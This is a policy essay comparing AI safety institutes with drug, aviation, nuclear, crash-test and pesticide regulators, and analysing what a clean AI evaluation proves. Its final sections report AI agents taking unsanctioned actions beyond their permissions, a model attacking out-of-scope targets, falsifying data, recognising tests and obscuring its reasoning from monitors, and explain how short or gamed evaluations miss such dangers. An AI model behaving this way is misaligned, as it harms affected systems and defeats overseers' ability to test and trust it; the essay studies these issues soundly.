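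Industry has more influence every five years, when the fee law comes up for renewal. The FDA discusses its fees and performance goals with companies beforehand, and if the law lapsed, the agency could not collect most of its review budget. According to the industry group BIO (2026), the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers when earlier laws were close to expiring. The current law expires in September 2027. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links the fee laws to faster reviews and a more cooperative relationship between the FDA and industry.

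It is uncertain whether faster review has made drugs less safe. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites research in which drugs with priority review, a faster track, were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval. But the priority drugs also had a larger median health gain, 0.175 years of healthy life compared with 0.007 for drugs on the standard track. Priority drugs often treat serious diseases, for which doctors accept more uncertainty, so the extra label changes don't prove that hurried reviewers made more mistakes.

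An AI institute that depended on developers' fees, like the industry-funded body that Demis Hassabis proposed, would face the same renewal problem and have far fewer companies to fund it. Losing one large developer's contribution could force it to cut staff. The FDA has some protection from this because companies must pay its fees if they want to sell drugs.

### What the FAA did not know about the Boeing 737 MAX

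The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. It sets the detailed safety requirements, and the manufacturer tests the aircraft against them. The manufacturer's own employees then do much of the official checking as the FAA's "authorized representatives", while the manufacturer continues to pay their salaries.

Delegation gives the work to the engineers who built a modern airliner's thousands of parts and systems and know them best. It also lets a small agency certify many designs. But the FAA depends on those engineers to tell it when something important has changed.

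Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight before it crashed. In March 2019 another faulty reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

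The main congressional inquiry was the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It traced how knowledge of MCAS failed to reach the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew that Boeing had this evidence, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.
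- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Calling it new might have brought closer scrutiny and more pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, it got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who gave permission did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

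In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorized representatives who responded reported "undue pressure". The committee also documented cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but a separate audit by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog supports its central finding. The audit concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. It also found that Boeing's system did not give the representatives enough independence. Yet Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process. The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, but it didn't know enough about MCAS to see why it should.

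The FAA also hesitated after the first crash. It warned pilots about the fault. In December 2018, an internal analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. This fits the worry that a body that has approved something will be slow to admit a mistake, although the FAA may have thought that its warning would be enough.

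Boeing bore most of the legal consequences. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Suing the FAA is much harder. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), a case about a fire on an earlier Boeing aircraft, the Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue the government over the FAA's policy of spot-checking manufacturers' work. FAA officials therefore answered mainly to Congress, investigators and the press.

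Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and they face fines for knowingly withholding this information. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who will act on its behalf, and the law bars companies from interfering with these employees' work. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the assessment of a new critical system.

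The 2020 law kept delegation, however. In February 2021 the inspector general made 14 recommendations, including one for a better rule on adding new technology to old aircraft designs. That recommendation and one other were still open in June 2026. An expert panel created by the law found in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities to retaliate against authorized representatives.

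The closest AI equivalent to delegation would be an arbiter that relied mainly on developers' own reports to judge whether a capability line had been crossed. Even with full power to stop a release, it could miss a danger that the developer's staff knew about. AISI has access to the model itself, so it can gather independent evidence, but a short test may not reveal a change that the developer makes a week before launch.

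### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission had a different conflict. Congress created it in 1946 to run the government's nuclear programme, and in 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. The commission then had to develop nuclear weapons, promote commercial reactors, and make sure those reactors were safe. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997) says the commission wanted to avoid inflexible rules that would slow the industry's growth.

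Regulation also received less attention and money than the other two jobs, according to a history published by the NRC, the commission's successor as regulator. The commission tried to manage the conflict by giving regulation its own director in 1961 and moving the regulatory staff to a separate building in 1963, but the same commissioners still oversaw both sides.

The emergency cooling dispute showed why that was not enough. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency cooling water escaped before it could reach a simulated reactor core. The result cast doubt on the calculations used to license full-sized reactors, though it did not prove that those reactors would fail. The commission's reactor development division, which wanted to build new kinds of reactor, controlled much of the safety research that could have resolved the doubt. At public hearings that began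 in 1972, some of the commission's own scientists disputed its cooling rules.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even supporters of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. That year Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both. Its work went to two bodies, which opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development, and the NRC took over safety.

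This reform separated promotion from regulation but left testing and judging together. The NRC still assesses an applicant's safety case, writes the rules and grants the licence. In one respect, the 1974 law brought testing and judging closer, because it gave the NRC a research office to check companies' claims without relying on the agency that promoted reactors.

The split did not immediately create a strong regulator. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the NRC. Later critics complained instead that a regulator responsible only for safety had little reason to worry about useful reactors going unbuilt. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The NRC must now take more account of both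 the danger of allowing unsafe reactors and the harm of blocking useful ones, but another agency still promotes the industry.

The nuclear case is therefore a good argument for moving CAISI and AISI out of departments that also promote AI. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, and AISI has been in the Cabinet Office since the UK government broke up DSIT in July 2026. But the nuclear case is a weak argument against letting either institute judge capability lines.

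### What carries over to AI

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the planned review of frontier models to FDA approval of drugs. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, objected that the draft order was voluntary and gave classified testing to an intelligence agency. By July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

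The most important thing AISIs lack is the legal power to withhold approval. A drug company hands over its trial data because it can't sell the drug otherwise, and the burden of proof is on the company. An inconclusive AISI test doesn't stop a release. A legislature could change this. It could also copy the FDA's control over early trials, for example by requiring developers to give notice before they give a new agent internet access during training.

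Settled standards would take longer to create. Drug reviewers can use decades of experience with controlled trials, and a heart drug's effect on deaths means much the same in every trial. Experts still disagree about which results show that an AI model is dangerously good at hacking. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation for frontier AI deserves serious consideration but recommends several preparatory steps first. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests borrowing from export controls, which set public thresholds for encryption strength and computer performance but keep the government's assessment methods secret. Developers would then know when they faced a review. But a model's hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key, because it depends on the model's tools, instructions and computing budget.

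AI models also change more easily than drugs or aircraft. Every approved pill should have the same composition, and a manufacturer needs approval for a significant change to an aircraft's design, but a developer can alter a model's filters, tools or instructions overnight. An approval system for AI would therefore have to specify which changes require a new test. The redesign of MCAS on the MAX escaped proper scrutiny even in a system built to control such changes. A rule that let developers decide which changes were significant would have the same weakness.

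Another difficulty is that developers release new models faster than regulators approve drugs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If approval had taken 9.9 months, the median for recent drugs, the model would have reached the market in February 2027. By July 2026, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6, and in September it launched GPT-6 Astra. Developers would have spent most of the year waiting to sell models they could already improve on, and defenders would have waited for tools that could find flaws in their software.

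Many AI tests can be finished faster than drug trials. A cancer trial has to wait for patients to recover or die, but an institute can run hundreds of copies of a model at once. Harms that build up slowly, such as users' growing dependence on a model, would still need study after release. Under its accelerated approval program, the FDA approves some drugs on early evidence and orders further trials. An AI regulator could likewise permit a limited release and set a date for reviewing the evidence, as long as it had the power to withdraw permission afterwards.

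Any such system would need many more staff. The FDA's drug review programme used 5,153 staff-years in the 2025 financial year, and its fee records show the equivalent of about 119 full applications. That is roughly 43 staff-years per application, although the total also includes work on early trials and drugs already on sale. At the same rate, AISI's technical staff of just over 100 could handle only two or three models a year.

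AI reviews may need fewer people than drug reviews, because reviewers don't have thousands of patient records to check. But an institute that runs its own tests also does work that the FDA leaves to drug makers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which compared nine high-risk industries, recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI and estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. With fewer staff, an AI approver would have to rely on developers' employees for much of the checking, as the FAA did with Boeing.

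## Bodies that test or investigate but do not approve

The FDA and the FAA can withhold permission, which AISI and CAISI can't do. Many other safety bodies also lack that power, but some have still changed how companies build cars and fly aircraft. Others produced sound findings that nobody acted on, or findings that their clients had distorted.

### Why Congress moved the crash investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't write a safety rule, ground an aircraft or order a regulator to do either.

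Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. Lush and Hinton write in *National Transportation Safety Board* that it was independent in name but received its money and administrative support through the department. The department also contained the FAA, so investigators depended on an organisation whose rules and air traffic controllers they might have to blame for a crash. Congress took the board out of the department in 1974. *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, published by the NTSB, quotes Congress's reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency.

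Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a court to punish anyone who disobeys. It must send its budget requests to the president and Congress at the same time, and no other agency may demand to approve them first.

The same title of the U.S. Code requires the transport secretary to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for what it accepts and reasons for what it refuses. The board publishes both the recommendation and the reply. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for recommendations the board marks as urgent.

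A refusal under this system leaves a record. In 2019 the board asked the FAA to bring all air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards. The FAA replied that a newer rule on how operators manage risk already dealt with the problem. The board disagreed, explained why, and in 2025 closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action". The FAA did not make the change, but anyone investigating a later air tour crash can read what it refused to do and why.

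### How often regulators follow the board's advice

By the end of 2025, the board had issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed more than 13,000 of them. Recipients had carried out the recommended action in 82 per cent of the closed cases, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Counting open recommendations, the share adopted so far is lower, perhaps about two-thirds.

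The 82 per cent figure is also a poor measure of recent years. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent in every year from 1988 to 2008. If these rates are cumulative, as their steadiness suggests, a few years of refusals would hardly change them. In 2025, the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 per cent. For recommendations to the FAA, the numbers were 9 and 6.

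A regulator can also go years without doing what the board asked. At the end of 2025, the board considered the response unacceptable for 197 open recommendations to the department's agencies and the Coast Guard, including 60 to the FAA. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's analysis, which found that the federal railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how any one regulator behaves. It is also an inexact measure of the board's influence, because some recipients would have made the change anyway.

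### The collision warning that took 18 years

Most airliners broadcast their position by a system called ADS-B Out. A receiver, ADS-B In, lets pilots see nearby aircraft and can sound an alert. The National Transportation Safety Board urged the FAA in 2008 to get aircraft equipped with the receiver, but the FAA never required it.

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter's crew heard no alert before the collision. In *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said that with ADS-B In they would have heard one 48 seconds before impact, and the airliner's crew would have had 59 seconds' warning instead of 19.5.

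The collision had other causes besides the missing receiver. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's decision to run a helicopter route close to a runway approach first among the causes. It lists the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In, as a contributing factor.

The FAA had an argument for waiting, because a regulator has to consider a rule's cost, while the board can recommend whatever would make flying safer. Homendy told senators that a receiver costs a few hundred dollars and works with a tablet and a headset. AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reports that the main American pilots' union wants the equipment built into the flight deck instead. That would cost more, but cost alone is a weak excuse for 17 years without a rule, because the FAA could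 have started with the busiest airspace.

The board got a much faster response to a narrow request. In March 2025 it urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway concerned, and the transport secretary acted immediately. Its final report in January 2026 made 50 recommendations. The Air Current reported that by May the FAA had fully addressed seven of those it received, and that its published replies about some others were vague. In July, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many serious gaps were no closer to being fixed.

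The Senate voted unanimously in December 2025 to require ADS-B In, but the bill fell one vote short in the House after the Pentagon objected to its cost and security risks. In April 2026 the House passed its own version by 396 votes to 10 (CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*). On 17 November leaders of both chambers announced an agreement in principle, but the rules for military aircraft were still unsettled (CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*). The board's advice may become law 18 years after the board gave it. The board also called for a collision-avoidance system after a crash in 1969, and that too took about two decades and an act of Congress.

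### Cars that nobody approves before sale

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does more than advise on car safety, but it doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. It writes the safety standards for American cars and can force a recall. The maker runs its own tests, certifies that the car meets every standard, and starts selling it. NHTSA later buys a sample of models from dealers and checks them against the standards. If it finds a breach or a dangerous defect, the maker has to notify owners and repair the cars for free. Makers can challenge a recall order in court, though most makers recall cars before NHTSA orders them to.

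This system lets new models reach buyers quickly, and NHTSA needs far fewer staff than it would to approve each one. However, drivers may find a defect before the regulator does. General Motors sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open in some of them, but an agency panel decided against it. General Motors recalled the cars only in 2014, about a decade after its engineers learned of the problem, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA fined the company $35 million, about two hours of its revenue, for reporting the defect late. This was the largest fine the law then allowed.

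Many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair, but a developer can switch off an AI model on its own servers for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Nobody can recall a model that users have downloaded. A system that acts only after sale also would not address harm during training and testing, like the harm AI agents caused in 2026.

NHTSA also gives cars star ratings, but a car with few stars is still legal to sell. It began publishing crash-test results for consumers in 1979, from frontal crashes at 35 miles an hour instead of the 30 that the legal standard required, and introduced stars in the 1990s. In 1994 NHTSA looked at real head-on collisions between a car with a good score and a car with a poor one, and found that the driver of the car with the good score was 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die. By the mid-2000s, almost every new model earned four or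 five stars in the frontal test, so the rating no longer separated good cars from average ones, a problem AISI also faced with its longest cyber tasks. NHTSA introduced a harder scheme for 2011 models.

### How published crash scores changed car design

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has even less formal power than NHTSA. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups back it, and it publishes star ratings for cars that national authorities have already approved for sale. It can buy any of those cars from a dealer, so a maker can't avoid a test by refusing to cooperate.

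In Euro NCAP's first results, published in February 1997, the Rover 100 received one star for protecting its occupants. Sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making the car by the end of the year, though the design dated from 1980 and was near its end anyway. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 earned four that July.

In 2002, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall checked the ratings against Swedish crashes. In two-car collisions, people in models with three or four stars were about 30 per cent less likely to be killed or seriously injured than people in models with two stars or no rating. The study supports the test as a measure of safety. It doesn't prove that publishing the scores made cars safer, because European law and engineering were improving at the same time.

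Crash tests in the United States provide better evidence that scores change designs. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began testing crashes in which the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Makers strengthened their cars, and many earned the top rating. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with that rating, and only one did well enough for a top rating there. General progress in engineering would have helped both sides, so the difference suggests that makers had been designing for the published test.

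AI developers could likewise train a model to do well on a known test without fixing a related weakness. AISI keeps its test details confidential, which gives some protection against this. Running unannounced variants of a test, as the insurers' institute did, would also give some protection.

A more serious obstacle to copying star ratings is that they rely on customers avoiding products with poor scores. Car buyers do this because they are choosing their own family's protection. But the victim of a cyber attack usually didn't choose the attacker's model, and some customers will want the model with the strongest hacking skills. Euro NCAP had a milder version of this problem with pedestrians, who don't buy the car that hits them. For years it rated pedestrian protection separately, and many makers neglected it. In 2009 it made the pedestrian result part of the overall score, so makers could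 no longer neglect pedestrians and still get top marks. Published findings about dangerous AI abilities would therefore need an audience other than ordinary customers, such as insurers, large public buyers or a regulator.

### Glyphosate and the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses whether the active substance in a pesticide meets the safety criteria in European Union law. The European Commission must then propose a decision, and the member states vote on it.

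The EU's approval of glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, was due to expire on 15 December 2023. In July 2023, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reported that it had found no "critical areas of concern". It also reported gaps in the data, including on consumers' exposure through food, and a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 uses that the manufacturers proposed.

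Those findings are compatible only because EFSA calls a concern "critical" if it affects every proposed use and so prevents approval. A danger to mammals in 12 of the 23 uses is therefore not critical. EFSA is formally an adviser, but when it uses this term it also says whether the substance fails a legal test, which is close to judging whether a line has been crossed. It does not say whether governments should accept the remaining risks, or on what conditions.

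The Commission proposed renewing the approval for ten years. The proposal needed the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. It fell short on 13 October and again before an appeal committee on 16 November. France and Germany, which together have about a third of the EU's population, abstained both times. There was no qualified majority against renewal either, so EU rules left the decision to the Commission. On 28 November it renewed the approval until December 2033, with conditions that included a ban on spraying crops to dry them out before harvest.

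Because of the separation, France could argue for restricting glyphosate to uses with no good alternative, and did not have to ask EFSA to change its findings. The outcome was less satisfactory for anyone who thinks elected governments should decide how much risk to accept, because the governments did not reach a decision and the Commission relied heavily on EFSA's conclusion when it decided for them. If ministers failed to agree on what to do about a model, an AISI finding could settle the matter in the same way, even though AISI had only been asked for evidence.

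EFSA's position also depends on things AISI lacks. A manufacturer that wants approval must supply its studies, EFSA must publish its conclusions, and the Commission can't simply ignore them. The EU budget pays for EFSA, so it wouldn't lose income by displeasing a pesticide company.

### The test house before the Grenfell Tower fire

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former British government laboratory, is a cautionary case. After the government privatised it in 1997, it earned money from manufacturers that needed fire tests for their products while also advising the government on fire safety.

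On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published on 4 September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. It also found that BRE's work on external walls had suffered since 1991 from unprofessional conduct, poor reporting and a lack of scientific rigour, and that in some cases BRE had put pleasing existing customers ahead of rigorous testing and public safety.

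Celotex made most of the insulation on the tower. In 2014 a wall containing its product failed a large-scale fire test at BRE. Celotex had a second wall built with fire-resistant boards hidden at critical points, and it passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards, and the inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit. Celotex then marketed the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall.

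Another insulation maker, Kingspan, relied for years on a 2005 wall test, although it changed the product the following year. The test covered one complete wall, so it did not show how the same insulation would perform in a different wall. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it cited a test of an early checkpoint to support claims about the finished model, or a test of a chatbot to support claims about an agent with internet access.

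Paying clients were only part of the problem. In 2001 BRE ran a publicly funded test for the government on a panel of the type later used on Grenfell Tower, and the panel burned violently. The government kept the result confidential and did not tighten the rules. The test had provided an accurate warning, but the government had no duty to publish it or respond.

The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator take over the testing and certification of products. In February 2025 the government accepted the idea of a single regulator but refused to let it test and certify products, because that would create a new conflict of interest inside the regulator. The government shared the inquiry's worry about who pays the tester but gave more weight to separating the tester from the rule-setter.

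### Four conditions for influence without authority

Bodies that tested without the power to approve worked best when they could get evidence without the consent of the company they were examining. They also worked best when they published their findings, someone had to respond to those findings, and their budgets didn't depend on the companies they examined or the regulators they might criticise.

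| Body | Guaranteed access | Publication | Duty to respond | Independent budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, by law | Yes, the transport secretary | Yes, Congress funds it directly |
| Euro NCAP | Yes, to any car on sale | Yes | No, but buyers react | Mostly, though makers pay for some tests |
| EFSA | Yes, applicants must supply data | Yes, by law | Yes, the Commission | Yes, from the EU budget |
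| BRE's cladding tests | No, clients chose what to submit | No | No | No |
| AISI | Not before release | Usually, by choice | No | From developers but not from ministers |
| CAISI | Not before release | Largely halted since June 2026 | No | From developers but not from the administration |

The conditions are not equally important, and none guarantees success. Euro NCAP succeeded although no one had a duty to respond, because customers responded anyway. The NTSB has all four conditions and still waited 18 years for an agreement on ADS-B In. Its budget is also less independent than it looks. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) went straight to the leaders of Congress, but the $145 million it asked for was the president's figure. In May 2025 the White House also removed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. Four cases are too few to prove that these conditions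 made the difference, rather than the regulator with real powers behind each successful body.

AISI and CAISI partly meet one condition because taxpayers fund them and developers don't. But both sit in departments that also promote AI. AISI has been in the Cabinet Office since the government abolished DSIT in July 2026, and CAISI is in the Commerce Department. Their position resembles the NTSB's before 1974. AISI usually publishes important results, but no public rule requires it to. CAISI mostly stopped publishing reports in June 2026.

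Neither institute has guaranteed access to models before release. After release they can pay to use a model, as Euro NCAP buys cars, but this access is less useful. Euro NCAP tests the same car that dealers sell, whereas the public version of a hosted model has its safeguards switched on, and the developer can change it the following week. The institutes have access comparable to Euro NCAP's only for models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's.

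The duty to respond is missing, and it would be the easiest to add because it needs no new laboratory and no cooperation from developers. If the NTSB's 90-day rule had applied, a minister who received AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026 would have had until 27 December to publish the government's planned response or its reasons for doing nothing.

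## Implied endorsement and blame when testers clear a model

A duty to respond matters most when an institute finds something alarming. When it finds nothing alarming, people may conclude that the model is safe, even if the institute never said so. A tester clears a model when others take its statement or silence to mean that the model is safe to release, so an adviser can clear a model without intending to.

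### Four forms of clearance

An explicit pass is a statement that a release may go ahead. AISI and CAISI don't give one, but the Trump administration did in June 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the administration had approved a limited release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 two weeks after blocking the model. GPT-5.6 received a similar approval before its public release, which *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (Digital Journal, 2026) dates to 9 July. These approvals showed that officials would allow the releases, but not which dangers they had ruled out.

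A finding of "no line crossed" covers only the capability lines that the institute tested. AISI doesn't judge whether lines have been crossed, so its closest equivalent is a report that it looked for a dangerous behaviour and didn't see it. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". In July 2026, agents in an AISI test took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Those agents used newer models and had more freedom, so the December statement may have been accurate when it was made, but it was out of date by then.

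A developer can also mention the institute in a launch document without reporting its results. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote in the system card for its o1 model that the American and British institutes had tested "a version" of it, but left out their findings, according to a repost of the card, *OpenAI 放大招 12天第一项论文* (2024). The institutes published those findings separately, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

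The last form is silence after known testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and then largely stopped publishing. A company that knows CAISI has tested a model and hears nothing more may assume the result was good, when CAISI might have classified the result, privately warned the developer, or run out of time.

An institute's silence can also mean it didn't test the model. AISI published nothing about Mythos 5.1 at its launch because Anthropic hadn't supplied the model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* adds that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. A customer who knew AISI had tested earlier Mythos models could easily have assumed it had tested this one too.

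### How developers and institutes describe the same tests

OpenAI described outside testing of its o3 model in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a set of answers collected by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. OpenAI said it had worked with both governments' institutes and several private testers "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". It reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which findings to include.

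The word "validation" suggests that the testers confirmed OpenAI's view of its model, but the AI Safety Institute (AISI) described its role more cautiously. It called its evaluations preliminary and not comprehensive, and disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. Later, in 2024, it wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A reader who sees only OpenAI's description would probably have more confidence in the model than AISI intended.

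OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives far more detail, including results from AISI's simulated supply-chain test. Astra attacked targets outside the scope of the test in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The card also includes AISI's caveats that the tests were simulations and covered only a small range of bad behaviour. A reader of that section would be unlikely to think AISI had endorsed Astra.

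Fewer people read a long system card than a launch summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor and cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", but it doesn't mention AISI or the simulated attacks. It does warn that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, and it links to the full card. Someone who read only the summary would learn that outsiders had tested the model without learning that one of them had found it attacking software it had no permission to touch.

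Anthropic came closest to claiming an endorsement when it brought back Fable 5 in July and reported CAISI's praise for its safeguards. By then CAISI had stopped publishing most of its work, so readers couldn't easily check that claim against a CAISI report.

Governments also send mixed messages. In its December 2025 announcement, the department warned that AISI's trends report was not an assessment of real-world risks. It then described AISI's work with companies and the benefits of "making sure these technologies are safe and reliable". A reader could reasonably think that AISI makes sure AI models are safe, which is the impression AISI's disclaimer was meant to prevent.

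### What a clean result proves

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models cross a capability line for cyber attacks. An institute's test catches 80 per cent of those models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The table compares this test with a weaker one that catches only half of the models over the line.

| Out of 100 models | Test that catches 80% | Test that catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
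| Over the line and flagged | 16 | 10 |
| Over the line but cleared | 4 | 10 |
| Below the line but flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Below the line and cleared | 72 | 72 |
| Share of cleared models that are over the line | 4 of 76, or about 5% | 10 of 82, or about 12% |

A clean result from the better test is useful evidence, lowering the chance that a model is over the line from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. But one in 19 cleared models would still be over the line, or about one in eight with the weaker test.

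In general, if *p* is the chance before the test that a model is over the line, *c* the catch rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, the chance after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The chance that a model is over the line, as estimated before testing, matters as much as the quality of the test. If half of all new models were over the line, a model with a clean result from the better test would still have an 18 per cent chance of being over it. As models become more capable, the starting chance rises and the same clean result becomes less reassuring.

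A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two testers make independent errors and each uses the better test, the chance that a model was wrongly cleared falls to about 1 per cent when both clear it. If both testers miss the same four models, the chance stays at about 6 per cent. A system card that lists several outside testers is therefore less reassuring if they all had the same few days with the same version of the model.

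The chance of catching a model also depends on how far over the line it is. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats a set of tests as an attempt to find the highest level of danger an AI system can reach. Testers record the highest level they see, so their result is a lower bound on the true level. In the simplest version, the tests are equally sensitive at every level, and the chance of catching a model a distance *d* above the line is 1 − e^(−*kd*), where *k* measures how sensitive the tests are.

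If such a test catches 80 per cent of models at a given distance above the line, it catches 96 per cent at twice that distance and only 55 per cent at half that distance. This calculation puts danger on a single scale, which real dangers don't fit neatly. But it is common sense that a test would miss more models close to the line, and this is awkward for an arbiter, because its rulings matter most for those models.

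### What lowers the catch rate

Short access is the most obvious reason testers might miss a danger. In 2024 AISI planned automated tests taking a few days, fuller tests taking one to two weeks, and expert studies taking several weeks. The longer tests would follow only if the shorter ones produced worrying results, so experts might never examine a danger that the quick tests missed. AISI acknowledged that it didn't know how often that would happen.

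AISI also ran short of time with Astra. It measured some abilities that could help the model hide its reasoning from a monitor, but it couldn't complete tests of Astra working as an agent. It therefore made "no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". Apollo Research, a private tester, had three days for testing and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them.

Testers may also receive an earlier version of the model. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of Astra, so its evidence didn't cover any later changes. CAISI had a better arrangement with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, because it had early access and then also attacked the version OpenAI released.

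Limited tools and computing can make a dangerous model look weak. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* reports AISI's advice that readers always consider the computing budget when interpreting a cyber result. The scoring method can hide problems too. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* cites Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, who pointed out that older tests of AI agents checked only the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked a flight. An agent that stole a password while booking the flight would pass such a test.

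Models that recognise when they are being tested are a newer problem. Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples at one high setting and 50.6 per cent at its maximum setting. Apollo saw little misbehaviour in its main test, where Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But it concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra so often suspected a test and the testing period was so short.

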